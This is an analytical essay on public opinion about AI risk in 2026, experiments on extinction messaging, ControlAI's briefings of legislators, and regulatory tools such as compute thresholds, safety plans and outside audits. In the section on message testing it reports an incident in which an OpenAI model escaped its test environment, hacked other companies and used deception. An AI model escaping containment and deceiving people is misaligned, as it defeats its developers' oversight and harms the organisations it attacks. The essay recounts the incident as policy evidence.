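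Two of three polls from 2026 found little change in general unease about AI. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference within the margin of error. Only 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, when it was 53%. But Semafor reported that in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Pew also conducted its survey before most of the summer's news about rogue AI, and its question about daily life might not capture fears of extinction.

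### Support for regulation

Large majorities want the government to do more about AI, but the size of the majority depends on the wording of the question. In an October survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, and included 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who said they loved AI. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

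Quinnipiac found more support for a more specific proposal, with 86% in favor of requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed. This may be because safety standards are hard to object to, while some people associate "regulation" with bureaucracy.

Support for a halt is even more sensitive to wording. In a poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll in which over two-thirds of about 1,300 likely voters backed a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But when Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, and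 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

Many people will therefore accept a pause if a pollster offers nothing milder, but they would prefer a slowdown. Few seem to object to the technology in principle. In a survey published in July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it.

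Americans also disagree about who should write and enforce the rules. Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the public is unlikely to accept voluntary promises from them in place of law.

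When the AI Policy Institute tested specific policies against each other in June 2026, voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The least popular proposal was preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The ranking deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for mandatory standards and chose the wording of the alternatives, but it is consistent with Quinnipiac's finding.

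### Differences between the parties

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September.

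The partisan gap is narrower on policy. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and Navigator found that 74% and 61% wanted more regulation. Republicans who are only mildly worried may still want AI companies to be regulated. This is fairly good news for campaigners who fear a partisan split, but party leaders could exploit the 24-point gap on how serious the risk is.

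Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Almost everyone in that poll chose a party, which suggests that much of the apparent preference is weak and disappears when people can reject both.

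### Preferences in seven countries

Most polls ask about one policy at a time, so respondents can support everything that sounds good. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead asked respondents to compare pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and pick the better one in each pair. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare.

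The proposals differed in three respects, which the researchers varied at random:

- The aim was either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

This design is called a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

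Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at it 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (about 56% to 44%). These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. They imply that when the aims differed, respondents chose safety about 60% of the time. That is a clear majority, but well below the 86% who endorsed safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. The 60% figure is probably a better guide to how people would vote if opponents of a safety law offered an attractive alternative.

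Preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. They also varied by country:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or technology firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
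| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

The two countries that lead in AI were the only ones without a preference for international rules. A treaty on advanced AI would need both, so this is discouraging for anyone who hopes public pressure will produce one. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries are protecting a competitive position, as they do in trade policy. Yet support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa.

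People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no clear difference. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, but favoured government rules more strongly. If policymakers resemble that group, they may underestimate how much the public wants safety.

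The experiment is a limited guide to public attitudes toward catastrophic risk. Respondents thought about AI at work, in policing and in war, and they could have taken "people's safety" to mean protection from anything from a biased algorithm to an autonomous weapon. The experiment also took place before the events of 2026.

Older German data show a different role for ideology. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people considered the planned EU rules adequate. The link with perceived adequacy fits the thermostat model. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the EU rules.

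### Salience

Few Americans name AI as a leading national problem. Every month Gallup asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In results from the second half of 2026, 1% named computers or technology, while 38% named an economic problem, 26% the government and 9% immigration (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). The 1% figure may slightly understate interest in AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it might answer "unemployment".

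Polls that let people choose several issues produce higher figures:

| Poll | What respondents chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, second half of 2026 | The most important problem, in their own words | 1% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Their top two issues | 6% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | The top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% |

Navigator's figure rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September, and no other issue on its list grew as much during the year. By October AI was level with crime and taxes, which candidates routinely campaign on, but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

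Other polls before the November midterm elections show the same leading issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported on 29 October that voters' main priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found in July that voters most wanted candidates to talk about the economy, by a wide margin. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, although half of those voters said it was moving too fast. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned that poll and is unlikely to have wanted AI to rank so low.

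Even believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction does not seem to make people rank it highly as an issue. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters held this belief, and 25% held it but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters, or roughly 7% of the believers, who put AI in their top two. Among everyone else, the share was between 5% and 6%. So few people ranked AI this highly that the difference could be zero. Some believers may think nothing can be done, or may expect the danger to arrive long after the next election, while high prices affect them every week.

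Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports on a survey in which Gallup asked a similar open question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Economic problems were the most common answer in most countries, and the United States was one of only nine where politics came first. AI's low rank in the five-country surveys by Trippenbach and colleagues fits this pattern.

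Congressional staff judged voters' priorities accurately in the spring of 2026. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93%, and AI or data centres by 6%. Navigator's later figures suggest that this judgment may already be out of date, but the cost of living still mattered most to voters in October.

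## Which messages move people, and does talk of extinction help?

Warnings about extinction convince some people that AI is dangerous, but few people choose extinction as a reason to act. Many experiments measure only one of these effects, so their results can seem to conflict. Campaigners need both, because believing AI is dangerous doesn't by itself make people treat it as a priority. In Jain's poll, most voters who thought extinction was likely still left AI out of their top two issues.

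### Jobs and children compared with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction directly with other themes in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition, contact a representative or take similar action. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

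This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people pick it as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst, all divided by the number of times they see it. In a survey of this size, each message appears about 3,500 times. If people picked one as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times (invented figures), its score would be (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or 0.2. People have to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every message important.

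Jobs scored highest, followed by children. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests the exact wording mattered little. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Respondents more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and only reached fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern a catastrophic risk, appealed to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may find a familiar kind of catastrophe easier to take seriously than a machine takeover.

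MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The survey had no control group, and it recorded what people said would make them act, not what they did. It also tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of the ways to talk about it. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero.

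Messages about jobs scored highest, but they may not create political pressure. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Children may be a better theme for a campaign for new laws, since parents can't solve that problem by retraining.

Average scores also don't show how messages affect the people most likely to take part in a campaign. In June 2025 the researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups using 15 questions about attitudes, then looked for groups that were both worried about AI and politically active. One group, the "Tech-Positive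 Urbanites", are enthusiastic AI users who join protests more than most people and fear for their own jobs. Another, the "World Guardians", are older, wealthier and more progressive, and worry more about future generations than about themselves. An argument about humanity's future might work better with the World Guardians than its average score suggests, but the message test did not report results for these groups.

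### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. They acknowledge that they infer all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

One possible reason talk of extinction drives people away is that they avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they dismiss the message. The researchers suspect that the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has this effect. But they also show that searches about AI rose most when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were about death too, so the subject alone can't be enough to drive people away.

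People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster may seem unrealistic to them. If this were the main obstacle, telling people that the danger was close should alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment that tested a similar idea. Two researchers, Menon and Zhang, told randomly chosen groups that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who heard the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard a distant one. The experiment was about jobs, not extinction, but it suggests that telling people a threat is close does little by itself to alarm them. It is also a bad sign for campaigns that rely on fear of unemployment.

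The third explanation is that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. Parents can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers attribute the influence of the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* partly to memories of the Second World War. This explanation is the most plausible of the three, but tests from 2026 suggest that a danger may not need to be personal to engage people if they can see that it is real.

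### The effect of a real incident

The survey predates the sharp rise in public awareness in 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory's measure of awareness rose ten percentage points in the eight months to August, amid heavy news coverage of AI systems out of control. The extinction message might well score higher if the test were repeated.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows how such news could change people's reactions. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did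 not.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other companies and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. The story probably worked because it was true rather than because it was personal, since the victim was a technology company and not someone like the participants.

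The evidence is weak, however. Engagious does not report how many people took part or what scores they gave. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, which may account for some of the improvement. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as "dehumanizing" instead of claiming that AI makes people dumber.

Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, then warning of catastrophe, and finally proposing specific rules. The order of the argument may matter as much as the choice of theme, but MaxDiff could not have tested this sequence because it compares individual messages with one another.

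Participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for emergencies, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently. A campaign may therefore be able to win approval for a law without convincing people that AI threatens extinction, though people can approve of a law without considering it a priority.

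### Do extinction warnings change what people believe?

In December 2022 and April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested articles and videos about extinction. Participants listed likely causes of human extinction, as in the Observatory's awareness surveys, and estimated the chance that AI would be the cause. They then read or watched one item and answered the same questions again.

The first round had 500 American and Dutch participants. After seeing an item, an average of 40% added AI to their list or moved it higher, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, which is mildly reassuring given the concern that warnings encourage an arms race.

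The second round tested seven items on 350 Americans, with 50 people for each item:

| Item | Rise in average estimated chance of extinction | Rise in average concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
| The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue | about 8 points | 1.5 |
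| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article quoting an AI "godfather" | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article was probably the bluntest of these, and it raised estimates the most. That counts against the idea that stark language makes people reject the message, although small differences between groups of 50 could easily be due to chance. The Observatory suggests that the Fox News items had less effect on awareness because participants trusted Fox News less. But the items also differed in content, so trust may not be the reason.

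These tests probably overstate the effect of a warning. There was no control group, and people who have just read about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when asked about extinction. They may also guess which answer the researchers want. The Observatory did not check whether opinions lasted for weeks or months. Paid participants also had a reason to finish the article, while a reader outside the study who dislikes thinking about death can skip it.

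A smaller pilot by Wilson, who advocates more public outreach on AI, had similar weaknesses. A hundred Americans, including 20 of Wilson's friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts, and 79% said it made them more concerned. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between texts were not statistically significant.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave the 13-minute talk himself, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people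 raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 keeping them the same.

The talk moved newcomers most. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is encouraging for campaigners who can reach new audiences, but most of this audience was already sympathetic. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Attendance, like book sales or video views, shows how many people a message reached but not how many it persuaded.

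### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they believe the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* took this view and wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and discuss "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk assessment, responds to that editorial.

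*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is based on three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first two, in February and May 2024, had 3,000 participants each, and the third, in June, had 4,800. Half of the May participants were British, and all the others were American. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to see five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short introductory text. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

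The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Because these experiments had a control group, they are better evidence than the Observatory's that extinction warnings change beliefs. But the effect was small, and people still thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe and more within AI's capabilities.

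Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people see AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. The only hint of distraction came in the second, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such effect. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses in all, so a stray result like this is not surprising.

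These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about whether talk of extinction draws institutions away from those problems, because a person can rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has limited space and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

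Another version of the objection is that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it. It also accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by using the discussion to promote self-regulation. That is more a reason to watch what executives propose than to stop discussing the risk.

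### Can everyday concerns lead to rules against catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to win public support by talking about everyday harms, then use that support to pass laws that also reduce larger risks, including extinction. For example, anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this strategy with environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single political cause.

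They acknowledge that the plan could fail if legislators stop at age limits or parental controls. Even a testing law could fall short, since testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm provides little evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control. Somebody has to explain the larger danger to legislators, even if most voters never hear about it.

Honesty is another reason for campaigners who fear extinction to say so. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs may lose the trust of people who find out. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez advises campaigners never to change their message to please a particular party, because politicians will notice the inconsistency.

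### What happened when campaigners briefed legislators?

García Martínez works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Its staff began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked them to sign a short statement. Parliamentary staff and MPs who saw the draft warned that nobody would sign a statement that used the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026. The first ten were the hardest to persuade. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters started introducing their colleagues, and recruitment became easier.

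This shows that the word "extinction" does not frighten off every politician. On extinction, though, the statement says only that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk a global priority, and signatories do not have to say that they agree. The statement itself claims that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

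*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed evaluation of the campaign and compares it with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and won 125 signatories with about three staff working on parliament. Almost half of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. This rate probably overstates how persuasive the briefings are, because politicians who agree to a meeting are likely to be more open to persuasion than those who refuse.

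The evaluators calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly more than the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, which recruited 87 MPs in its first year. But they count from December 2024, and García Martínez says the briefings began in September, which would make the rate about 75 a year. The People's Pledge figure also counts only MPs, whereas 32 of ControlAI's 125 signatories sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest were in the unelected House of Lords. Even so, the result is impressive for a small organisation that started without contacts in Parliament.

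Public pressure had a much smaller direct effect. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which the evaluators credit with only five to ten signatures. The emails may also have helped indirectly, since García Martínez says they made MPs more aware of the issue. The most successful comparison campaign, the Big Ask, had mass support. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Briefings may be the quickest way to get a politician's signature, but passing a major law may also require public pressure.

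By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). These figures do not show whether the briefings changed anyone's opinion. The briefings led to parliamentary hearings in Canada, and Britain's House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026.

British supporters then tried to change the law. In March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to obtain powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk, and required a report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. The House of Commons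 debated the bill on 16 June. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected them all. The shutdown powers were not among the three, and the bill passed its third reading without a vote.

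## How can a government regulate a danger that has not yet appeared?

The amendment ControlAI helped draft combined regular reports with a power to shut down AI systems. Most proposals for anticipatory regulation contain both, because a government facing an unfamiliar danger has to learn about it and needs legal authority to act on what it learns. The usual instruments, in the order they would affect a new model, are a scope test, a published safety plan, a risk assessment, an outside audit, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and a power to delay or block the model.

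### Which models do the rules cover?

A scope test determines which developers have to comply with the other rules, and therefore which ones the government should watch. Most tests use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, because dangerous abilities are expected to appear first in the largest models. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that computation is the best first filter available. It tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The company that supplies the chips can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Because computation costs money, a threshold also exempts most small companies.

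For many language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". It is below 10²⁶, the level in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and in a US executive order that President Trump later revoked. The model would therefore face strict duties under the AI Act but none under the other two.

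The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act also let developers calculate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 56 days to train the example model. The owner of the data centre would probably notice a project of that size.

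Both methods leave room for argument about what to count. The Commission includes the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, even if the developer later discards that data. It excludes failed experiments and the training of "parent" models in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so a company could keep a huge model in-house and sell a distilled version below the threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

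### Why do compute thresholds go out of date?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, but estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a two- to sixfold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run.

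At any of the rates below, a developer could soon match the example model without reaching the EU's threshold:

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | about 10 months |
| 6-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ | about 6 months |
| 60-fold | 4 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²¹ | under 3 months |

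The leading developers would not escape this way, because they use their efficiency gains to build better models. Computation for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the successor to the example model would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed even the higher threshold. A fixed threshold therefore still covers the newest models but misses those that match older models with less computation. This gap is serious if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because the tenth company whose model can help a novice build a biological weapon creates as much risk as the first and may be less careful.

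A legislature cannot easily solve this by lowering the threshold on a schedule. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gain to one design change, the switch to the transformer architecture behind today's language models, and finds that gains are much larger for big training runs than for small ones. Future progress could be just as uneven. There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that models above it may prove harmless, and that as computation gets cheaper, the threshold gradually covers smaller companies that cannot afford the paperwork.

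Training computation has also become a weaker guide to a model's ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 veto. Its answers improve when it has more time to reason about a question, which uses computation after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train but outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold imposes a duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs.

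### What would a different test change?

A capability test would cover any model that could do something sufficiently dangerous, however little it cost to train. This matches the concern most closely, but nobody can apply the test until the model has been built and tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

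Some proposals would regulate companies rather than individual models, for example companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Rules for a whole company can address risks that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or hundreds of small models working together. A company's budget also changes more slowly than AI technology. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that thresholds based on company size could cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

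A rule that covers only expensive models can miss a small company with a dangerous one. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the covered models, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new law.

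Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June 2026. The framework would cover companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The model in the worked example would be covered only if a large company had built it. Anthropic accepts that the law may later need a capability test, and proposes that an agency review the criteria every year.

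An imprecise scope test does limited harm if it only determines which models the government examines. Heim and Koessler, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), recommend using computation to select models for examination and then testing those models to decide which safeguards they need. The scope test can include some harmless models, but any dangerous models it misses will go unexamined.

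### Safety plans and risk assessments

In a safety plan, a company explains how it will look for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it will use and who will make the decisions. Regulators, journalists and employees can then compare the company's conduct with its promises. This approach assumes that developers understand their models better than officials do and will notice new dangers sooner. Anthropic would require companies to publish and follow their plans, name a responsible executive and certify compliance every year.

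If a rule only holds a company to its own safety plan, the easiest way to comply without becoming safer is to promise very little. The company can also rewrite an inconvenient promise. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asserts that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. ARI concludes that government has to set the standards, because a law that only enforces a company's own plan rewards the company for writing a weak one.

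Some useful information is too sensitive to publish, so governments can also require confidential reports. Such reports need not be burdensome. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send officials one email every few months.

A risk assessment applies the plan to a particular model. Before training, the assessment is a forecast based on the planned computation and the behaviour of earlier models. Before release, the developer can test the finished model, which gives the government much better information, but by then a dangerous model may already exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that this matters because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, so anyone who obtains the files can copy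 them easily, and a developer could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

The Centre for Future Generations wants developers of the riskiest systems to provide safety guarantees before development begins. It points out that Meta's LLaMA model spread beyond its intended users by accident. But nobody knows how to guarantee the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban.

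Testing before release leaves a developer many ways to get a reassuring result. It can test a model without the software tools that customers will later connect to it, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both found that such additions can create dangerous abilities. It can put little effort into drawing out the model's best performance. It can test only its products while using a more capable model internally. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this last problem with a public risk report every six months, which would cover internal models substantially riskier than those on sale.

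### Outside audits

An outside auditor who does not profit from a model's release can give the government a second opinion on whether the company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Under Anthropic's proposal, every covered developer would have to hire at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would test the company's most capable models, read the uncensored risk report, question the company, and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions.

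A developer could meet a requirement for outside evaluation by choosing the most lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", or by giving a good evaluator too little time. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in the most important cases. Companies could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on one client.

These safeguards require enough competent evaluators to choose from. ARI argues that a private market for such audits does not yet exist and that government has to do them at first. But government is also short of AI experts, since private employers can offer them many times an official's salary. Winter and Bullock describe both the United States and the EU as struggling to recruit them. Britain's AI Security Institute is the main exception, with roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

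### Incident reports and whistleblowers

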